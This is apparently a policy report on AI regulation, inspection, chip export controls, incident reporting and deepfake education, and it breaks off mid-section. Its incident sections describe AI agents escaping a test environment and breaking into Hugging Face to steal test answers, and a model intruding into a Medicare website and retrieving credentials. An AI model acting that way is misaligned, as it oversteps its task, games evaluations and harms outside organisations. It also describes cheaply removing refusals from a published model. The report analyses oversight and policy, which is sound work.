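DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company published in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (short fragments of text). Training it therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one, yet the model was among the best available at the time.

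California's law covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but not ordinary fraud. Each developer writes its own safety framework, which explains how it will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them, and the law mainly holds it to those promises. A cautious company therefore takes on more legal risk than a careless one if it promises more. The EU's law is stricter because it requires developers to assess and reduce the risks. One way for them to show that they have done so is to follow a voluntary code of practice. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not.

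The penalties differ even more than the duties. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of annual revenue, which would be $900 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion. The same company would take in enough to pay California's $1 million fine in about 18 minutes. A court could find several violations, and a public lawsuit would be embarrassing, but the fine alone is unlikely to deter a company of that size.

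Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 large developers will also need an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require this. The experiment in Gujarat raises the questions of who chooses the auditors, who pays them and whether anyone repeats their tests.

### Has federal law overridden the states?

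No federal statute has overridden the state laws, but President Trump's administration has tried to weaken them in other ways, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state laws.

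Pressure on states may weaken their AI laws even without a federal statute. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over the original. No court had ruled on the suits, so it is unclear how much they influenced the decision.

Members of Congress disagree about how much power to leave the states. A bipartisan House draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws on AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state laws, but in exchange would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of another House bill, the FRONTIER Act,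 proposed in November to keep any state law that is more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill must still survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation.

### The EU AI Office starts asking questions

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has some of the powers of an inspectorate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three that took effect on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, to withdraw the model from the European market.

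The European Commission's *Article 92* allows evaluators to ask to use the model through a software connection or to examine it by other technical means, including its source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would also let them inspect the model's weights and the computers that run it. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a developer that refuses to provide information or access faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the rules, which reduces the incentive to hide violations by refusing.

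The office has few people to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people. A Commission official told Soares that the AI safety team had 38, out of 145 staff in all. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office. Few companies train the most advanced models, so the office has far less to cover than American workplace inspectors, who have millions of sites. But each model is very difficult to examine, and the developers have far more staff who understand it.

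The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there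 had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

These incidents were not misuse, because nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations, but they may determine how early the office can step in. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the office therefore has no power over testing. If they are right, the office may have to wait until a model is on the market before it can check whether the model would help someone build a weapon. By then, malicious customers could already be using it.

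So far the office has relied mainly on what companies tell it. Uuk summarises an open letter from researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament, which urged EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. The letter also said the EU should learn to verify developers' claims, such as how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests. Officials would also need to check that a developer's list of its models was complete, the kind of check that nuclear inspectors failed to make in Iraq.

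### Government testers who need permission

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They mostly work under voluntary agreements with developers and have no general legal right to examine a model against its developer's wishes.

Companies that agree to testing can give testers very good access. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had let the British institute use versions of its models without some of the usual safeguards and see the private reasoning of its safety monitor. The institute's testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways round its protections against biological misuse. The American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within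 one working day. This account comes from OpenAI, which may have left out less flattering findings, but it shows that testers found specific faults a malicious user could have exploited.

This arrangement is weak because a developer can withdraw its permission, limit what testers see or release the model before they finish. Developers with the most to hide are the least likely to agree to testing. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and share safety test results, but Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A statute would be harder to cancel, though companies might then share only what it required.

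### Chips as a chokepoint

Advanced AI chips are harder to make than almost any other product that governments control. Nvidia in the United States designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines that print their finest details. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China.

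The number of chips needed for a large training run gives some idea of how much smuggling matters. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which perhaps 40% are useful in practice. To reach California's threshold in 90 days, a developer would need:

**10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips**

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the size of an illegal trade from advertisements, news reports and customs records. A developer with 140,000 chips could do four such runs at once, though smuggled chips probably end up with many buyers. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network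 that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, partly by relabelling them with the name of a fake company. Like Khan's customers, the buyers relied on false paperwork and third countries.

Some of the ways around the export rules were legal. When the first rules took effect, Nvidia designed a slightly weaker chip for China, the H800, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The United States banned exports of that chip in October 2023. It has also loosened the rules at times, and in December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

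The controls have still caused difficulty. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. One interview isn't enough evidence to judge how far the controls slowed Chinese AI. The shortage of chips may also have encouraged more efficient methods, which benefit everyone who trains a model.

Chip controls restrict governments and companies that want to train their own models. They do little to stop fraudsters, who need only an account with an AI company or a model small enough to run on a home computer.

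### Published and copied models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it in private. The developer can't refuse a customer, close an account or see what people ask. If the AI Office ordered the developer to withdraw the model, the official download would disappear, but existing copies would still work.

Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues retrained the largest version of Llama 2-Chat, a model Meta had published, so that it almost never refused a harmful request. They spent less than $200 and used a single chip. A law requiring Meta to install such safeguards would not have protected people from users who removed them.

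A better safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that small models trained on text without information about biological threats were much harder to retrain to provide it, even with 10,000 steps of further training. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. A law could require developers to filter training data this way and test the model before publishing it, because after that the law can no longer affect every copy.

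Publishing an AI model helps inspectors by letting any government or university study the original without asking permission. But inspectors don't know who has the modified copies or what those copies can do.

A model's abilities can spread even if its developer does not release the weights. A model with a trillion parameters fits on a portable disk, and a thief can copy it without removing the original, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. A rival can also train a new model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A distilled model may gain many of the original's abilities without its safeguards, and its developer may be outside the jurisdiction of the original developer's government.

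Supporters of open weights argue that publishing a model's weights lets independent researchers find faults and stops a few companies from controlling the technology. These are real benefits, and most published models are not capable enough to help much with a catastrophic attack. The case for restricting publication therefore depends on what a particular model can do, which has to be tested before release.

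### Can inspectors treat AI like nuclear material?

Some people who want an international AI treaty take the IAEA as a model. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Training a dangerous AI model takes an input that inspectors can count.
2. Inspectors can find the sites where developers use it.
3. There are few enough developers for inspectors to cover.
4. Governments will let the inspectors in.
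5. Inspection worked for nuclear material under these conditions.
6. Inspection can therefore work for AI.

Nuclear inspectors have been good at checking declared material but poor at finding secret programmes. If AI inspection works the same way, inspectors could at best expect reliable knowledge of the data centres that governments declare.

Chips are the obvious input for inspectors to count because they have serial numbers, come from few manufacturers, and are used by the tens of thousands in a large training run. But the number of chips needed for a given model keeps falling, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation required to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need about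 3,200 in just over two years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold and visiting more sites.

Counting chips also doesn't show what they're used for. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge whether a model's abilities were dangerous. That is harder than measuring how far a country has enriched its uranium.

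The sites should be visible, at least for now, because 32,000 chips with their cooling and other equipment use about 45 megawatts, as much electricity as a town of nearly 40,000 American homes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a monitoring network that would combine data on power use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit a site when something looked wrong. But an ordinary data centre can use just as much power, so the network would raise false alarms. A developer could also spread a training run over several smaller sites. Inspectors would have even less chance of finding a finished model, which needs far fewer chips to run.

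CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has proposed inspecting military drones for AI chips and checking that any chips found cannot control the drone's weapons. The proposal still needs practical testing, and it would not help inspectors judge a general-purpose model in a data centre.

Only a few developers work at the frontier, so a small inspectorate could cover them if it could hire the right people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors trying to catch misuse of downloadable models would have far more people to cover, because anyone with a suitable computer can run a published model, whereas nuclear inspectors can ignore everyone who has no uranium or plutonium.

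Rival governments have sometimes accepted very intrusive inspection. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has a database of such agreements, and four teams used it in April 2026 to look for lessons for AI:

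- Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, found that countries inspected each other directly in 58 of the 61 verification arrangements in two-party treaties. In treaties with more members, about half the arrangements used an international body.
- The same team found that international bodies made up only 21% of all the arrangements but were responsible for 9 of the 13 that allowed for challenges to a suspected violator.
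- Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the strength of verification from 0 to 100. START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, got 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention got 19. The team concluded that politics explained such exceptions better than the danger of the weapons did.
- Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, found that nearly 40% of 128 agreements had no oversight at all. Countries made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

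Supporters of AI inspection can point to the strong treaties between Washington and Moscow, and sceptics to the weak ones with many members and the lack of new agreements. But the evidence is limited. The teams worked for only two days, and one of them chose its own weights for scoring the treaties' features. More importantly, they assessed what treaties allow inspectors to do, not how often inspectors caught or deterred cheating.

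On this evidence, the United States and China would be more likely to agree to inspect each other's largest data centres than to accept a powerful world inspectorate. Each would be able to see its rival's sites in return for opening its own. Both would also need to protect trade secrets and military work, which the United States gave as reasons for rejecting inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. Inspecting a data centre could expose much more of a company's valuable knowledge than monitoring the gate of a missile factory. An AI model can also change completely between annual inspections, whereas the missiles that Moscow and Washington could count took years to replace.

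Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that inspections start automatically when monitoring detects unusual computing activity, so that no government has to make an accusation. This addresses a weakness of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have never requested a challenge inspection. But governments would still have to accept the rule in a treaty and admit inspectors when it was triggered. Iran, for example, has a legal duty to admit inspectors, but they have not regained access to its enriched uranium.

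Canada has proposed a looser arrangement, an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter to EU leaders asked them to support it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which helps countries coordinate their financial rules but has no power to enforce them. If Canada's board worked the same way, it could help governments agree on thresholds and tests, but they would still need their own inspectors to check what developers do.

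## Warning systems and education for AI misuse

The first signs of AI misuse are often in the developer's own records, such as test results or a customer's suspicious requests. Regulators and others outside the company may notice nothing until a fake voice has persuaded an employee elsewhere to transfer money or a hacker has broken into a hospital's network.

### Who finds out first

| Source of warning | Who learns first | When | Who can act |
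|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The developer, sometimes a government tester | Usually before release | The developer |
| Developer's monitoring of accounts | The developer, then anyone it tells | During or after the misuse | The developer, and victims it warns |
| Government cyber alert | Companies and the public | Usually after attacks have begun | Owners of vulnerable systems |
| Mandatory incident report | A government office | Hours to weeks after the developer finds out | The office, if it has the power |
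| Whistleblower | A regulator or journalist | At any time | The regulator |
| Public incident database | Anyone who looks | Usually after news reports | Nobody in particular |

Testing an AI model's capabilities can give warning of dangerous ones before any customer uses it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because its tests could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a weapon of mass destruction. But testers can miss an ability they don't know how to elicit, and their results don't show who will attack or when.

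Whistleblowers matter most when a company hides what it knows. *AISN 63 California's SB 53 passes the legislature* points out that California's authorities will need their help to learn whether developers are obeying the state's AI safety law, SB 53. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final version mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may not qualify.

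Public databases reach a wider audience than other warning systems but have less influence. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, relies heavily on news reports, so it rarely includes incidents that companies have kept private. Researchers can search it for patterns, but nobody is required to respond to new entries.

### Propaganda and hacking campaigns

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, the news site The Record reported. According to OpenAI, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets.

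The bans took ChatGPT away from these operators, but the operators also used traditional methods and could switch to another company's model. The warning also came late for the public, since some of the Russian claims had already spread far enough to draw official denials. Publishing the details was still useful because an editor who learns that a contributor does not exist can withdraw the articles. OpenAI's figures measure what the operators published but don't show how many readers they persuaded.

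In September 2025, Anthropic's monitoring detected a group using its AI model Claude to break into computer systems. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. It investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. The group had tried to enter about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic did not tell the public until November, and some security specialists complained that its report lacked the technical details they needed to look for the same attackers elsewhere.

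Government alerts reach many more defenders but are less specific. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to the trade publication CyberScoop. The centre considered the attacks faster and cheaper than before but not novel, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October, Newsweek reported. Both alerts came at least about two months after the attacks began, and it is too early to know how many organisations improved their defences in response.

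Australia's experience suggests that a general alert may not be enough. Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026) reported a joint international warning in June about AI-powered attacks. In late September the government ordered its departments to urgently review their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). Some departments may have acted on the June warning without announcing it, but the news that an AI agent had broken into a government website prompted the order.

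### How quickly developers must report

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all cover incident reporting. California requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent threat to the public, the limit is 24 hours, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. New York's law allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

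The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

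These deadlines apply only to incidents that qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds that qualify in California: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also lists dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside a test.

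In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later explained that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Regulators need some threshold to prevent alarm fatigue, but this one excluded the kind of evidence they need.

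Californian reports also reach few people. They are exempt from public-records laws, and the governor and legislature receive only an anonymised annual summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for future policy and argues that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

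### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was misbehaviour by an AI agent rather than misuse, but it is a useful test of warning systems because news of an attack by a malicious customer would have to pass from the developer to the victim in much the same way.

OpenAI asked an experimental model, which lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products, to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that when the model had difficulty finding the figure, it discovered a way into the private part of a website, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model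 had accessed anyone's medical records.

Emails tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, show where the time went:

- **19 June:** The model broke into the website. OpenAI did not notice.
- **12 August:** By this date, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach. It was reviewing billions of old training and test runs because of the Hugging Face attack.
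- **10 September:** After another 29 days, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** Agency staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox.
- **19 September:** Nine days after the email arrived, the news reached the prime minister's office and the officials who coordinate the response to cyberattacks.

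A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second of these delays. Counting from 12 August, and assuming that each rule had applied to the breach and required a report to Australia:

| Rule | Latest date for the report | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| EU code, five days for a cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

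Even New York's deadline would have left Australia uninformed for 57 days after the break-in. The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the break-in, so monitoring its own models more closely would have saved more time than any of these deadlines.

The assumption behind the table is also generous. No one was hurt, so the breach would probably have fallen below California's threshold, like the attack on Hugging Face. Under all three rules, reports go to a regulator in California, New York or Brussels, which would then have had to tell Canberra. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has warned that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur. A duty to tell the victim directly would have suited this case better, because it could cover any unauthorised entry, however minor, without giving a regulator too many reports to handle.

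In the email, OpenAI also wrongly told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. The company's public statement on 28 September said that the model had retrieved some. A security team needs to know quickly about stolen credentials because an intruder can use them to return. First reports often contain mistakes, as this one did even after four weeks, which is an argument for sending them early and correcting them later.

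Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Australian parliamentarians that staff had seen the Medicare portal breach as a technical matter and so had written to technical staff. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon accepted it would have been better to contact government officials directly.

### What changed afterwards

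In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the access and for how it handled it. The company has restricted its experimental models' internet access, expanded its monitoring and promised to report such incidents immediately. In August, before the Medicare breach became public, it had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

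The Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also criticised the government's procedures, which worked well for malicious attacks but did not help officials recognise a new kind of incident. It recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with a time limit.

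Ministers accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. In November they announced plans for an AI regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). They are also considering making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

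Making reporting compulsory does not guarantee that it is prompt. Australia already requires organisations to tell its privacy regulator about serious data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 such breaches that Services Australia reported between 2018–19 and 2024–25. The agency took 50 days or more to report 117 of them, which is longer than OpenAI took after recording the Medicare breach. Reporting deadlines need penalties and someone to check whether organisations meet them.

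### Can people learn to spot fakes?

Without training, people are bad at recognising AI-generated material. Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 studies in 2024 and found that people correctly classified images, recordings, videos and text as real or fake about 56% of the time, which was not statistically significantly better than guessing. Training and other aids raised this to about 65%.

In 2025, Katie Gray and colleagues tested a five-minute lesson that taught people to spot AI-generated faces by looking for mistakes such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth. People without the lesson identified 31% of the fake faces, while a separate group who took it identified 51%. Among "super-recognisers", who have an unusual talent for remembering faces, the figures were 41% without the lesson and 64% with it. Participants were tested straight after the lesson, so the study did not measure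 how long the benefit lasts.

In another trial in 2025, Dominique Geissler and colleagues compared five kinds of lesson among 1,200 Americans, including written tips, a game, and practice with feedback. The best lesson improved people's ability to tell fake images from real ones by 13 percentage points, without making them trust real images less.

Other teaching has increased distrust. John Ternovski and colleagues reported in 2022 that warning American voters about deepfakes did not help them recognise manipulated political videos and made them more likely to think genuine ones were fake. Practice on specific examples may work better than a general warning, but the two studies differed too much to settle this. Prebunking games have also increased distrust.

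Teaching people to recognise cloned voices may be harder. In 2025 Sarah Barrington and colleagues found that listeners thought a cloned voice belonged to the same person as the real one about 80% of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. In an earlier experiment by Kimberly Mai and colleagues, playing people examples of fake speech beforehand only slightly improved their ability to detect it.

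AI can also write persuasive scam emails. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent personalised emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received fully AI-generated emails, 54% clicked on a link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share for ordinary spam was 12%. Training barely reduced clicks in the hospital phishing trial, and it is unlikely to do better against emails with fewer clumsy mistakes.

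The EU's AI Act includes a duty to educate, but only for people who work with AI systems. From February 2025, Article 4 required companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly and understand its risks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage such training. Uuk reports that member states compared their experience of putting the literacy rules into practice a year later. Neither version requires anyone to teach the public how to respond to misuse such as voice-cloning scams.

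### Habits that do not depend on spotting the fake

Sceptics of this kind of education argue that it becomes outdated as fakes improve. Teaching people to look for the wrong number of teeth is useless once image generators get the number right, and someone who remembers the lesson may trust a flawless fake more as a result. The trials do not rule this out, because each tested people on the fakes available at the time. Teachers could update their examples, but they would always be somewhat behind the fraudsters.

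An alternative is to teach people to verify who is making a request, which works equally well however convincing the imitation is. An employee who receives an urgent request for money can call the sender on a number already in the company's records. A family can agree on a secret word, as the FBI has recommended.

Two cases from 2024 show how a simple question can expose a deepfake that people may not detect by looking or listening. An employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong was suspicious of a message asking for a secret transaction, but was reassured by a video call in which fraudsters used deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. He transferred about $25 million. At Ferrari, an executive received a call in the voice of the chief executive. He asked the caller which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung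 up. These are only anecdotes, and companies are more likely to publicise a fraud they stopped.

A hypothetical company receives 1,000 requests a year to change a supplier's bank details, and five are fraudulent. A trained clerk who spots 70% of the fakes and wrongly suspects 10% of the genuine requests will stop three or four frauds and delay about 100 honest suppliers. If better fakes reduce the clerk's success rate to 40%, the clerk will stop only two. A clerk who calls the supplier to check 80% of requests will stop four frauds, whether or not the fakes improve. At five minutes each, the calls will take about 67 hours a year.

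The 80% figure is optimistic if nobody enforces the habit. Fraudsters create urgency or impersonate a boss to make checking feel rude or risky. A company can refuse to release any large payment until a second person has recorded the call, so the clerk does not have to decide whether to be suspicious. The caller must also avoid any number given in the message, and even a genuine number can fail if a criminal has taken over the phone account.

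The case for teaching habits, such as calling back on a known number, rests more on theory than on direct evidence, because trials of AI fakes have mostly measured whether people recognise them. A better trial would place fake calls to trained and untrained staff, count how many called back, and repeat the test months later with more convincing voices. For fraud and impersonation, it still seems better to teach call-backs before recognition, because they remain effective as the fakes improve. They are little help against propaganda, since someone reading an article by an invented journalist usually has no known number to ring.

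## How the safeguards depend on one another

A clerk who calls a supplier back and uncovers a fraud still needs someone to report it to, and the police can act only if the fraudster broke a law. If any of these safeguards is missing, the others achieve much less.

### Links in a chain

A law punishes an offender only if someone discovers the offence, traces it to the right person and then acts. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the law punishes about 51% of offenders. If the chance of discovery falls to 5%, it punishes about 3%, and better police and courts could raise that to 5% at most.

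Detection can be just as frustrating without a suitable law. Californian officials knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Both law and detection also depend on people who recognise a warning sign and report it to someone who can connect it with other signs. Nobody did this with the fumes near Aum Shinrikyo's compound.

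In the case of the gas CFC-11, all these links eventually held.

### The return of CFC-11

Manufacturers used CFC-11 to blow bubbles into insulating foam. When the gas reaches the upper atmosphere, it releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out such gases and report how much they made. Production of CFC-11 for foam and similar uses was supposed to end worldwide by 2010.

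Scientists can check those reports against the air, because:

**yearly change in the amount in the air = emissions − amount destroyed naturally**

Sunlight destroys CFC-11 slowly and at a roughly known rate, so if the gas disappears more slowly than expected, someone is probably releasing more of it. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported that its concentration fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, but only about half as fast afterwards. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

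Changes in high-altitude winds were a possible innocent explanation, but in the team's simulations they could account for at most half of the apparent rise. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, which suggested a northern source. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall together with industrial gases from eastern Asia. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely cause, because the foam would have had to start leaking about twice as fast.

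To find the source, scientists used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to catch plumes of pollution from the mainland. NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the monitoring networks, explains in its *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) that the scientists used wind data to trace the plumes mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China accounted for about half of the global increase. Nobody has located the source of the rest, because large parts of the world have no station nearby.

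Air samples could identify a province but not a factory. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, sent investigators who posed as buyers. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11. According to the India Environment Portal's summary of EIA's findings, traders told the investigators that most Chinese foam makers used CFC-11, because it was cheaper and made better foam.

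### The crackdown and the fall in emissions

China already had a law against making CFC-11 but had caught few offenders. Official figures for 2010 to 2018, reported by the trade news site Cooling Post, list 14 cases of illegal production and about 84 tonnes of the gas destroyed. The amount destroyed is less than 1% of the extra emissions in a single year.

China described its response in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Officials demolished two secret factories in July 2018, one behind a seafood-processing workshop, and a third in May 2019. Between August and October 2018 they inspected 1,172 companies and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan. They also gave inspectors portable detectors and trained 370 local officers to enforce the rules. Chemical companies offered rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for tip-offs.

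The most promising measure was probably controlling carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. Only 16 Chinese plants produced this chemical as a by-product, and from June 2019 the government kept inspectors at all of them every day.

| Period | World emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
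| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

In its *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel later put world emissions even lower, at about 45,000 tonnes in both 2019 and 2020, but it could not establish that all the unexpected emissions had stopped.

The fall was real, since two measurement networks recorded it and emissions of carbon tetrachloride and a related gas, CFC-12, also fell in eastern China. It is less certain that the crackdown caused it. Eastern China's emissions were already lower in 2018, and according to NOAA's factsheet, production dropped in 2017–2018, so some producers may have stopped before the study appeared in May 2018. The daily inspections at the 16 plants came too late to have started the decline, though they may have kept production from returning.

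The extent of the illegal trade is also disputed. China Daily (2019), a state newspaper, reported that the environment ministry said it had found no large-scale use of CFC-11 in foam. Six fines among 1,172 companies are consistent with that, but also with factories having been warned, because the inspections began a month after EIA published its report. The producers and traders who spoke to EIA thought they were talking to customers, so they may have exaggerated how common the practice was. Neither account explains the atmospheric data well unless inspectors missed a good deal of production.

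### Why it worked, and what is missing elsewhere

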